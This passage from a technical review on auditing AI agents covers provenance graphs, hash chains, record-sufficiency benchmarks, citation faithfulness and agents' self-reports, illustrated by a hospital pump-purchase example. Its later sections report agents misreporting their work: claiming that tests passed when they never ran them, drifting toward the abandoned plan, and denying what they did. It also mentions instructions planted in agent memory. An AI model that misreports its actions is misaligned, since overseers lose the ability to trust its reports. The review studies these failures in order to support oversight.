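Use, Generate and Derive keep their PROV meanings. Update, Trigger, Depend-on and Invalidate are stricter versions of PROV terms. For example, PROV can record that one activity informed another, while Trigger adds that the later activity would not otherwise have happened. Support and Contradict have no PROV equivalent, because PROV describes how items came about and does not compare their content.

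Order in time is deliberately not one of the relations, because a news article about B that the agent opened one second before recommending B may have had no effect on the recommendation. Even with clear definitions, people can draw different defensible graphs of the same run. For instance, they may disagree about whether a document that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues therefore advise anyone who scores such graphs to report how closely the human annotators agreed.

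### How much detail, when, and by whom

For an agent that auditors will examine, Wang and colleagues advise against recording everything as finely as the budget permits, down to each fragment of generated text. A step-by-step log already provides every Use and Generate link, and finer logging cannot show what a step depended on or whether a source supports a claim. They would instead spend the money on the ability to rerun steps and on a protocol for human judgements of support. The pump agent still needs a separate entry for each of the nine figures, because reviewers will question figures one at a time.

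The software has to capture Use and Generate links during the run. Reviewers can judge years later whether a source supports a claim, provided that the hospital has kept both. Tests of dependence need the saved inputs and the same model, so a hospital that rents its model should run them before the officer signs, while that version is still available. These tests also take a lot of computing, since testing each of the nine figures with ten repeats means running the agent 90 times, plus ten times with nothing changed for comparison. If the final choice comes from a weighted sum, anyone can recompute that step without the model, and only the steps that the model carried out need reruns.

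The surrounding software should write the record, since a model that logs its own actions may omit some or invent others. Wang and colleagues label each link by its origin. A link is instrumented if the software emitted it, inferred if a person or a model judged it afterwards, and declared if the agent itself asserted it. Declared links are the weakest evidence. If the agent's recommendation cites B's safety report, that citation is only a declared Support link until someone checks it. Without the labels, a reviewer could give it the same weight as a logged file access.

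### What tamper-evidence proves

If the software hashes each entry separately, someone can still remove a whole entry unnoticed. The usual remedy is a hash chain, where each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If an official deletes the entry that records a dropped offer, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry now before it. However, someone can still cut entries off the end without breaking a link, and someone with full access can rewrite the chain and recompute every hash. To expose both kinds of tampering, the software can regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party, such as the auditor. Then only entries made since the last deposit can be altered or removed undetected.

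An outside deposit also helps with dates, because an administrator can reset the clock on a hospital server. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* distinguishes the time recorded by the local system from external evidence obtained later. A deposit proves that the record existed by a certain time, though not when the approval took place. A digital signature shows that someone signed the entry with a particular key, but not that the officer had read the packet or was even the person at the keyboard.

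A chain, like a single hash, cannot show that the content is true, and it stays intact even if the software never recorded a dropped offer. Wang and colleagues point out that inferred links have the same limit, because the judgement behind a Support link may be wrong even if nobody has changed the link since it was recorded.

Tamper-evidence can also conflict with confidentiality, because a verifier may need to see content that the hospital must withhold. Wang and colleagues suggest that protecting the structure of the trace, meaning its items, links and order, may be enough. The chain then holds only hashes, and the hospital keeps the contents elsewhere under stricter access rules. However, hashing alone doesn't hide a value that has few possibilities. Anyone who knows that a hash covers a whole-euro price between €1,000 and €3,000 can hash all 2,001 possible prices and discover that B's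 is €1,400. The software can prevent this by combining the price with a long random number before hashing and storing that number with the confidential price.

### What existing systems record

Few agent systems seem to produce tamper-evident or signed traces. Wang and colleagues found no report of either in the descriptions of existing systems they compared. They also found that most systems do one or two jobs, such as recording runs, checking claims against sources or blocking unsafe tool calls, and that few combine detailed provenance with several uses.

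Tests of provenance are equally partial. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory to the final answer and the repair of errors. Wang and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into six families and gave each family the best rating any member achieved. Even with this generous scoring, no family earned the top rating for provenance relations, which required correct-answer labels for at least three of the nine relations. None earned it for recovery either, because no benchmark scores whether a system repairs its mistakes.

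These findings cover only the works the survey reached. Wang and colleagues began with 15 chosen works and followed citations in both directions, then rated the results together without an independent second coder. The comparison lists only each system's main function, so it may understate how many systems combine several functions. A system might also have log protections that its published description omits.

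Solozobov's analysis suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the architecture. He lists six kinds of evidence about a decision:

- the context, such as the data available;
- the logic that turned the data into a decision;
- the boundaries, such as thresholds, at which the decision would change;
- indicators of quality, such as a confidence score;
- any override by a person or escalation to a higher authority;
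- the times of events, with protection against alteration.

He then counts how many of the six each of four architectures produces without added logging or explanation tools. Rule engines, which apply human-written rules, produce five (0.83). Systems that combine machine learning with rules produce three (0.50), machine-learning models with human review produce one (0.17), and agentic systems produce none. A rule engine scores well because its rules are already a readable, versioned record of its logic and boundaries. A language model's reasoning is inaccessible and can vary from run to run, and no file records where its decision would change.

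Solozobov based the scores on his own reading of the architectures and measured no deployed systems. If evidence recoverable with extra tools earns half a point, the scores rise to 0.92 for rule engines and 0.17 for agentic systems, and the ranking stays the same. His "agentic" category covers only systems in which one agent delegates work to others, so the zero does not apply to every agent. The pump agent reads offers with a language model and scores them with an explicit rule, so it is closer to his combined systems. The analysis adds to the case for building agents that way.

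### Testing whether a record is sufficient

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), a benchmark for the records that agents leave, tests the common assumption that an organisation with a log can explain a decision. Its 64 synthetic cases put eight types of record, including provenance graphs, signed delegation records and logs from firewalls that screen tool calls, through eight conditions each. One condition leaves the record complete. Each of the other seven makes one change: it removes the delegation of authority, removes the policy, removes the context (such as the model version), introduces a conflict about who acted, cuts links between records, keeps only the final action, or keeps only documents written afterwards.

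A checking program must then decide whether the record is enough to show who acted, on whose authority, what the action was, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data or resources it touched, which versions were in use, and how strong the proof is. The main measure is the overclaim rate, the share of all cases in which the program accepts an insufficient record.

A program that checked only whether a trace existed accepted 56 of the 64 cases, 48 of them wrongly, for an overclaim rate of 75%. Checking for a valid data format gave the same rate, and checking for a signed ledger entry gave 50%. Two stricter programs accepted only the eight complete cases. One required four kinds of document, and the other applied a specific validity check to each type of record.

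The 75% follows from the benchmark's design. Six of the seven kinds of damage leave some trace in place, so a program that checks only whether a trace exists must fail on those 48 cases. The figure does not estimate how often real logs have such gaps. The results were identical for all eight types of record, so the benchmark gives no reason to prefer one type to another.

Solozobov's own scoring program, which examines each property separately, wrongly accepted no cases, but its default answer of "insufficient" guaranteed that result, and the two stricter programs matched it. Solozobov's program classified only 56% of individual properties correctly, and only 25% for what the agent had requested, been allowed to do or carried out. The benchmark therefore supports the modest claim that a log's existence does not make it sufficient, but it does not validate a tool for judging sufficiency. A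 hospital can easily use the same method to test its own check, by deleting the policy version from a copy of the pump record, or giving two names for the approver, and seeing whether the check detects the problem.

### Where records fail

A log can list every action without recording what authorized it. It might show that the agent sent B an order at 14:05 but not who had allowed the agent to place orders, or up to what amount. Solozobov explains that execution logs capture effects, such as calls and changed files, while the reason for permitting them often exists only in a prompt that the system discards. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), a pilot study of six vendor record formats, found the policy behind a decision fully recoverable in three of them (Bedrock, LangSmith and OpenAI) and structurally missing from the other three (Anthropic, Vertex and MCP, a protocol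 that connects models to tools). A buyer can supply the missing record by having its own software log the policy and its version at every permission check.

Records also fail when several agents share a decision. Suppose one agent collects safety reports, another collects prices and a third combines them. If each keeps its own log under its own run number, an auditor cannot tell which safety report the third agent used, and an offer that the first agent dropped will not appear in the third agent's log. Solozobov proposes identifiers that link each delegated task to its parent. Each agent's record should contain the task it received, the limits on its authority, the constraints it checked, the work it passed on and its output. The record need not include a transcript of the model's private reasoning. Every agent has to support this scheme, and if one of them runs on an outside vendor's service,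 the hospital may be able to log only what it sent and received.

An agent with long-term memory may draw on items whose origin is unknown. It might retrieve the note "Supplier B is reliable", which could come from the hospital's own fault statistics, from B's brochure or from a web page where an attacker planted it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk in an open-source agent platform that stores its sessions. Errors and injected instructions from one session can affect later ones, sometimes for other users. The memory systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed all support writing and retrieving items to some extent, but none fully handles conflicts between items or checks them against evidence.

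The record of each memory item should therefore include its source, its author, the time, and whether it is an observation or an inference. The software should also log every retrieval, so that if the note about B proves false, the hospital can find the decisions that used it. For an occasional purchase, starting the agent with an empty memory is simpler.

Records can be too long or too sensitive to keep in full. For a single purchase, storage is cheap, and most of the effort goes into reading and protecting the records. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions needs a scheme that records less. Solozobov's scheme has three tiers: required fields only, an intermediate tier with abbreviated logic and context, and a full record of all six kinds of evidence. A hospital might keep full records for pumps and required fields for routine orders of gloves. Nobody knows in advance which order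 will lead to a dispute, so the hospital should also keep full records for a random sample of the routine orders.

Sensitive material often has to be deleted sooner than the rest. If the hospital deletes a fault report that names a nurse but keeps its hash and links, an auditor can confirm that the chain is intact but can no longer check the number of faults. The software should therefore make a redacted copy when it first captures the report, and enter the hashes of both versions in the chain. The hospital can then delete the original on schedule, and an auditor can still check the number against the redacted copy and use its hash to confirm that the copy hasn't been changed.

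## Tying each judgement to its data source

Supplier B scores 0.4 for faults. A reviewer has to trace that score back to the figure of six faults per 1,000 device-years, then to a passage in B's safety report, and finally to what B counted. The record of the run covers only part of this path. It shows that the agent opened version 3 of the report and produced the figure six in the same step. It doesn't show whether the report contains the figure, whether the model took the figure from the report, or whether B counted its faults correctly. Any one of these can fail on its own, so the hospital has to check them separately.

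### Support and influence

Support and influence correspond to the Support and Depend-on links of a provenance graph, and either can occur without the other. Suppose the agent opens B's report, which gives six faults, but the model had already learned that figure from its training data and would have written six whatever the report contained. The report supports the figure but did not influence it. Suppose also that B's brochure calls the pump "the safest in its class", and the model records four faults instead of six because that sentence is in its input. The brochure influenced the figure, raising B's total from 0.60 to 0.70, but it is not evidence that B had four faults.

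Reviewers need to know both what supports a judgement and what influenced it. If supplier A challenges the award, the hospital must show that its sources support its figures. If a source turns out to be false, the hospital must find the decisions that source influenced, including those that never cited it. Wang and colleagues therefore keep one view of what supports what and another of how the run unfolded. Two runs can have the same support links even though the agent worked differently in each, so reviewers can't tell from a recommendation's citations how the agent arrived at it.

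### Whether the cited source contains the claim

The best measurements of citation accuracy come from tests of research agents, which search the web and write long reports with references. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on questions drawn from a pool of 130. They fetched the pages that the reports cited and had another model judge each claim against its page. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who opens a few links and finds relevant pages will therefore overestimate how well the sources support the report.

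Longer searches made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that a model working from many pages mixes up which fact came from which page.

Other benchmarks give quite different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality. Part of the spread comes from the counting rules. Onweller and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the page leaves it uncertain, and they apply a reference at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, both of which lower the score. A hospital's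 agent reads a few supplied documents and not the open web, so the hospital can't assume any of these rates apply and has to measure its own.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined where errors arise in three open-source research systems by checking each component's output against that component's own inputs. Its error categories are text that goes beyond the inputs, text that relies on an uncited input, text with no citation of its own, and text that cites only some of the inputs it relied on. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the component that assembles the report. About 31% of that component's errors were inventions, and the rest were citation mistakes.

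Components that summarised a single document made errors in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled, while an AI-Q component that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62%. These rates are approximate, because the automatic classification matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences, but the difference is large. The pump agent should therefore extract each figure from one document in a separate step and store the exact passage with it.

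The check must also go back to the original document, because a summary is itself generated text and agreement with it proves little. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026), a program condensed the retrieved passages before the answering model read them. The model's citations scored 0.86 for precision against the summaries but only 0.12 against the original text. Both scores depend on one automatic checker that nobody has calibrated against human judgement, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

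With only nine figures, all of this can be done by hand. The officer or a colleague can read each stored passage and confirm that it gives the right number for the right supplier, unit and year.

### Whether the agent used the source

A cited document can support a statement even if the model did not use it to produce that statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation, where the model answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a document that matches. The paper defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany and given a document naming Berlin may produce the same sentence and citation whether or not it drew on the document.

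Wallat and colleagues tested for this behaviour by appending a few words from a statement made by the model Command R+ to a document it had not cited for that statement, then asking the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

Those figures had no control for how often the model would have cited the document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control by comparing each run with the same run without the planted words. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, it correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they copied four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary.

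Planted words led the model to cite the passage containing them in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set of web texts. The control was essential for passages that the model already cited for some other sentence. Their raw rate was 79% to 90%, but the model also cited every one of them when nothing was planted.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web texts. This is unsurprising, because the reward never depended on the citation. Khan and Bhuyan concede that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model instructed to answer only from the passages has some justification for citing it. The test therefore shows that models attach citations by matching words, but it does not quite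 show that they answered from memory.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether models answered from memory. They changed a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the new value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the old one, it had relied on memory. Across six open models of up to about 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. The models larger than 1.5 billion parameters cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as for claims taken from the passages.

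The rate depends on how believable the false value is. When dates were moved by only two to five years, it was 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models tested that way. It also depends on what the model has memorised. One model relied on memory for 13.2% of the claims it could have made without any passages, but for only 2.9% of the others. So for the hospital, a fault rate that B has published for years is a greater risk than a confidential price, which the model can't have memorised.

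Automatic support checkers did not catch these cases. Abbas and colleagues tried several entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, and none beat chance by a useful margin. The researchers explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation looks sound. This is a good explanation for ordinary documents, but the edited passages in the experiment no longer contained the value the model gave, so the checkers should have detected the conflict. They seem to have been poor at detecting changed numbers, which is a reason to compare the pump figures digit by digit.

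*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can observe faithfulness from inputs and outputs, because the text may be identical whether or not a citation is faithful, so it examines the network's internal components instead. The argument is right for a single run, but changing the input over several runs does give evidence of faithfulness. A hospital that rents its model can use this method even though it has no access to the internal components.

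### Removing a source and running again

In the simplest such experiment, the tester runs the agent several times with B's safety report and several times without it, keeping everything else fixed, and compares the fault figures the agent records and the suppliers it chooses. If the agent no longer finds a fault rate for B, the report mattered. If it still records six, the figure must also have been available somewhere else.

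Removing a document to test its influence gives a misleading result when another document contains the same information. Suppose B's offer letter repeats the figure in the report. If either document is removed, the agent can still get the figure from the other, so neither appears to have had any influence. *MaxShapley* (2025) notes that leaving out one source at a time gives too little credit to sources with the same evidence. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every agent in a team has an identical clone and removing any one agent has no effect because its clone does the same work.

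A fairer measure is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a source over every possible order of adding the sources. The report and the letter would each get half the credit, since whichever is added first supplies the figure and the other adds nothing. But calculating the value exactly requires running the agent on every combination of sources. Nine sources have 512 combinations, which means 5,120 runs at ten repeats each. Simultaneously removing every document that contains the figure takes far fewer runs and is usually enough to answer the reviewer's question.

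Changing the figure is often better than removing it. The tester replaces six with eight in every document and checks whether the agent records eight. If the figure is only removed, the model may fill the gap from memory, whereas with a changed figure its output has to follow either memory or the documents. When Abbas and colleagues used one-at-a-time removal to detect claims from memory, it scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

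Substitution has its own problems. Abbas and colleagues at first left the old value in the titles of passages, and correcting this roughly halved the rates they measured. Larger models may also detect the substitution. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both the planted value and the true one, and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

The other difficulty is that agents vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, at the default randomness setting. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the inputs to those tools 0.69. The final texts matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a tester who compares the wording of two recommendations will almost always find a difference. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes several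 levels for comparing two runs, such as the decision, the set of tools and the order of tools, and notes that the same tools in the same order can still lead to different decisions. For the pumps, the important things to compare are the recorded figures and the chosen supplier.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing rare diseases in which noise looked like an effect of removing components. The system's developers removed components that ran after the diagnoses had been ranked and so could not change the ranking. The share of the 624 patients whose correct diagnosis came first still moved by one to two and a half percentage points, because the ranking model gave somewhat different answers each time.

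A hospital that runs its agent ten times in each condition faces far more noise than that. Suppose the agent chooses B in all ten unchanged runs and in seven of the ten without the report. If the report made no difference, the three exceptions would still all fall in the same group of ten about one time in five. The hospital would need more runs before concluding that the report mattered.

Replaying stored tool responses removes some of the variation between runs. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records every tool response in a normal run, then runs the agent again with the same responses except for one that the tester has altered. Changes to the web can't affect the second run, so any difference comes from the alteration or from the model itself. This control weakens once the agent makes a new call, because the tool has no stored response for it and must fetch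 a live one.

### Building a report from the trace

Removal tests take one source at a time. Vineis and colleagues go through a whole trace and compare what the agent acted on with what it had in front of it. A language model first splits the user's goal into requirements small enough to check singly, such as "establish B's fault rate". For each requirement, the method then establishes three things at every step:

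- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, which counts as its commitment;
- whether the trace contains internal evidence, meaning the agent's own text, such as its notes or what it typed into a tool;
- whether the trace contains external evidence, such as the output of a tool.

A "yes" counts only if it comes with a pointer to an entry in the trace. The language model proposes the answers and the pointers. Ordinary code then discards any proposal whose pointer is missing or of the wrong type, and assigns one of eight labels:

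| Commitment | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Example for B's fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | The agent opens the report, notes six faults and moves on to scoring |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded | It notes six faults without opening any source and moves on |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | It opens the report and moves on without a note |
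| No | No | No | Genuine gap | It has no figure and keeps searching |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | It treats the safety comparison as finished with no figure for B |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | It has noted six faults but keeps searching |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | The report it opened gives six faults, but it keeps searching |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | It has both the report and its own note, but keeps searching |

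Vineis and colleagues class the first four rows as consistent and the last four as mismatches. A hospital should move "self-grounded" to the mismatches, because that label would cover a figure that the model invented and wrote in its notes, which is a serious fault in a purchase decision. The labels also show only whether a source supports a judgement, not whether it influenced the judgement. An agent that opened the report but wrote six from memory would still be labelled fully grounded.

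For each step, the finished report lists the action, the observations, the state of every requirement and any mismatch. A language model then turns the report into a short narrative that may refer only to what the report contains.

Vineis and colleagues evaluated their method on 548 traces from three agent designs answering questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and HotpotQA. They compared it with two simpler uses of the same language model. In one, the model filled in the whole structured report by itself, and the method's narrator wrote it up. In the other, the model explained the raw trace directly. The full method produced an output for every trace, while direct explanation failed on 99 (18.1%) even after 20 attempts, in some cases because the trace exceeded the model's input limit.

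A person built a reference report by hand for each of 32 traces, which covered 12 questions. An entry counted as wrong if it had a single wrong status or pointer. The method's reports got 82% of the entries right on average, while those the language model filled in by itself got 6%. Results ranged from 90% for the easiest agent design to 64% for the hardest.

Human raters were also satisfied overall with 97% of the narratives from the full method, 55% of those based on the model's own structured report, and 31% of the direct explanations. They rated 73% of the direct explanations positively for apparent completeness, even though they judged 46% of them plainly unfaithful to the trace. In 104 paired comparisons with direct explanation across four criteria, the full method won 80, tied 23 and lost one. It also did significantly better than narratives based on the model's own structured report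 on every criterion except language, where one would expect similar results because the same narrator writes both.

A second language model rated the narratives for the whole set of traces. It also rated the full method above direct explanation, by 0.62 points on a four-point scale for overall quality but by only 0.07 for completeness. Its ratings were lenient, and it caught only 11 of the 33 narratives that people had rated poor overall. But when it could compare a narrative with the method's structured report, it caught 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful to the trace. A hospital that wants to screen narratives automatically should therefore give the checker the structured report.

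This is good evidence that an explanation built from checked entries is more faithful than one a model writes straight from a log. However, the human part was small, and all the tasks were questions with definite answers, not choices among rival offers. The method also does not check whether the trace's contents are true, so a figure copied from B's report counts as externally grounded even if the report is wrong.

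### Whether the source is right

Agents are poor at noticing bad data. Mazumder and Lia gave five agents tool responses with deliberate faults. The agents dealt properly with timeouts, error messages and similar failures about nine times in ten, but with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data only about half the time. In one test, the agents were asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five presented it as current, although the response included the year. On the weakest agent, automatic retries fixed most timeouts, but none of the remedies they tried did much for outdated data. The hospital therefore has to examine its sources itself.

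How closely it should look depends on how much an error would matter, and database research has a useful idea for working that out. One kind of provenance lists the inputs behind a result. How-provenance also keeps the way they were combined. For B's total, the inputs are the fault rate *f*, the price *p* in euros and the delivery time *d* in weeks, and the combination is

*T* = 0.5 × (1 − *f*/10) + 0.3 × (3,000 − *p*)/2,000 + 0.2 × (1 − *d*/20).

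With B's price of €1,400 and delivery time of four weeks, this reduces to *T* = 0.9 − 0.05*f*. Six faults give B a total of 0.60, but if the true rate is seven, its total falls to 0.55 and A wins with 0.58. The two totals are equal at 6.4 faults, a threshold the reviewer could not have found from a list of inputs alone. The reviewer also cannot rely on the reported "6" as it stands, because if B rounded it to a whole number, the true rate could be anything from 5.5 to 6.5, which is a range that includes the threshold.

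How-provenance also explains why removal tests fail on overlapping sources. In its notation, *r* × *s* means that a result needs both *r* and *s*, and *r* + *s* means that either is enough. Removing a source sets it to zero. If B's fault figure comes from the report or the letter, removing the report leaves 0 + *s*, and the result survives. If it needed both, removing the report would leave 0 × *s*, and the result would disappear. The step in which a language model reads a document has no explicit formula of this kind, so reviewers have to rely on the stored passage and the substitution test for that step.

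The fault rate is itself calculated as 1,000 × *n*/*y*, where *n* is the number of faults and *y* the device-years in use. Suppose that B's fault register lists 24 faults over 4,000 device-years, which gives a rate of exactly 6. If B left out two faults because it blamed the nurses, the true count is 26, the rate is 6.5 and A wins. If the 4,000 device-years include 300 for pumps that sat in a storeroom, the rate is about 6.49 and A also wins. B's safety report would give the rate as 6 in every case, so the agent could quote it correctly, use it faithfully and still recommend the wrong supplier.

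Reviewers therefore need to be able to trace the figure back to the fault register and see how B computed it. The hospital should ask all three suppliers for the number of faults, the device-years, the period covered, the definition of a fault and the rule for excluding faults, and the scoring program should compute the rates itself. If A counts only faults that stopped an infusion while B counts every alarm, their rates are not comparable, however accurate each one is. If a regulator keeps its own incident register, the hospital can compare the suppliers' counts with it.

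Fault counts vary by chance even when the register is accurate. If faults occur independently, a fleet that averages 24 per period will have between 19 and 29 in roughly three periods out of four, or about 4.8 to 7.3 per 1,000 device-years. The top of that range is well above 6.4, so the fault data cannot establish a lead as small as B's 0.02, and the officer should know this before signing.

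## Checking the agent's own account of its reasons

The pump agent might add this sentence to its recommendation: "I compared all three safety reports, gave safety the most weight, and found B the best choice overall." A busy officer may read only that sentence. But unlike the trace, a self-report is text the model generated, and it is not guaranteed to match the log. It may well be true, but the officer should still check it.

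A reviewer can check the claim about the three reports against the trace. The claim about weight is harder to check, because no log entry shows how much each criterion influenced a language model's decision. A reviewer can test that claim only by experimenting on the agent.

### What agents leave out

The evidence on agents' claims about their actions comes mainly from coding agents. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used these agents for real work, with 355,942 tool calls. They compared the plan the agent stated beforehand, the log of its tool calls, and its final message to the developer. To make the three comparable, they sorted every planned step, logged action and claim into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

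Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. For their second measure, recoverability, a language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied. The researchers compared this list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missing and wrong entries. The average was 0.20. This score doesn't measure how much a developer would recover, because the reader was a language model.

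Both figures depend heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made only four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Even if all four claims were correct, they would cover no more than 7% of the actions and get an F1 of only 0.13. The results show that nobody can reconstruct a run from such a report, but they don't show that the reports are inaccurate.

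Omission is not necessarily deception, since every summary leaves things out. Agents do sometimes deny what they did, as OpenAI said of one of its own in October 2026, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions about intent. How much an omission matters to a reviewer depends on the action left out. A report can skip a second opening of the same file, but it should mention that the agent dropped a supplier. Omissions are also a poor warning sign, because the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

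The researchers also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method failed its validation. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, and a language model judged the rest. When the researchers checked 99 of the model-judged claims by hand, they found support for 36%, while the model had found support for 67%. Agreement was 0.185 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They therefore drew no conclusion from the method's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The other step that used a language model, extracting the plans, passed a similar check.

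This failure shows that a language model may be too lenient when a hospital uses it to compare self-reports with traces. Reviewers can look for mismatches like those in the hand-checked cases. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a status check. In the pump example, the agent might claim to have verified B's fault rate in a run where it never opened the fault register.

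Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards the plan when the work departs from it. They treated the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* as sequences of action types, and used LCS, the length of the longest series of items that two sequences share in the same order. Then

divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*)/|*P*|, and repair = LCS(*R*, *P*)/|*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*)/|*R*|.

Divergence is zero if the log contains every planned step in the planned order. Repair is positive if the report is more like the plan than the log. The median repair score was zero, so reports were not generally more like the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and when agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports were typically more like the plan than the log.

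Part of this relationship is built into the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so repair cannot be positive. The highest possible repair score rises with divergence. But the formulas don't force repair to be positive when divergence is high, so there is probably some real drift, though its size is uncertain. If the pump agent planned to open three safety reports and failed to open C's, the officer should check with particular care any claim that it compared all three.

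### Whether a model can state the weights it used

Suppose the hospital removes the scoring program and lets the language model choose a supplier directly. When the officer asks how it weighed the criteria, it answers 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for price and 0.2 for delivery. To test whether models can answer such questions correctly, researchers need models for which they can measure how much each criterion actually affects the choice.

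Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, produced such models by fine-tuning (further training) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made on behalf of 100 characters. Each character made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew five random weights for each character, one per attribute, and used them to determine the character's choices. The training data included these choices but not the weights.

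The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. The researchers also asked the models to report their weights in separate sessions, where the models could not see their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out guesses from common sense as the explanation.

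A second round of training, on correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75 in the two models. It also raised the correlation for new kinds of decision, where the models used preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80. A correlation of 0.5, though, means that the reported weights account for only about a quarter of the variation in the actual weights. Reports that accurate are much better than none, but the officer could not rely on them to tell whether safety had a weight of 0.5 or 0.3.

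Researchers also disagree about what the models were doing when they answered. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact about them, such as his preference for high ceilings. The model might then recall this fact when asked, without examining how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues instead that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from introspection. It cites an experiment in which a model showed awareness of a taste for risk that it had learned only through a vector added to its internal activity.

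The answer matters most to a reviewer when something unusual has happened, because a stored fact describes how the model usually chooses. If a sentence in B's brochure led the model to overlook the fault rate on one occasion, an explanation based on the stored fact would still give safety as the top priority.

Singh and colleagues found another reason to be cautious, this time about a different kind of self-report. Earlier work had shown that a model can sometimes detect when researchers directly alter its internal activity. Singh and colleagues also tested models without altering their activity, only telling them in the prompt that they were obsessed with some topic. Two models that had detected the real alterations often reported an alteration in this case too. When given a choice between the two explanations, the models could not reliably tell which was correct. They seem to have been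 responding to a general sign that something was odd.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and newer tests have had more varied results. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the design on open models. Early in training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the random weights closely (0.82), but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After three times as many training steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about equally well but reported badly, with a negative correlation in two sizes, so a model's good choices are not evidence that it can explain them.

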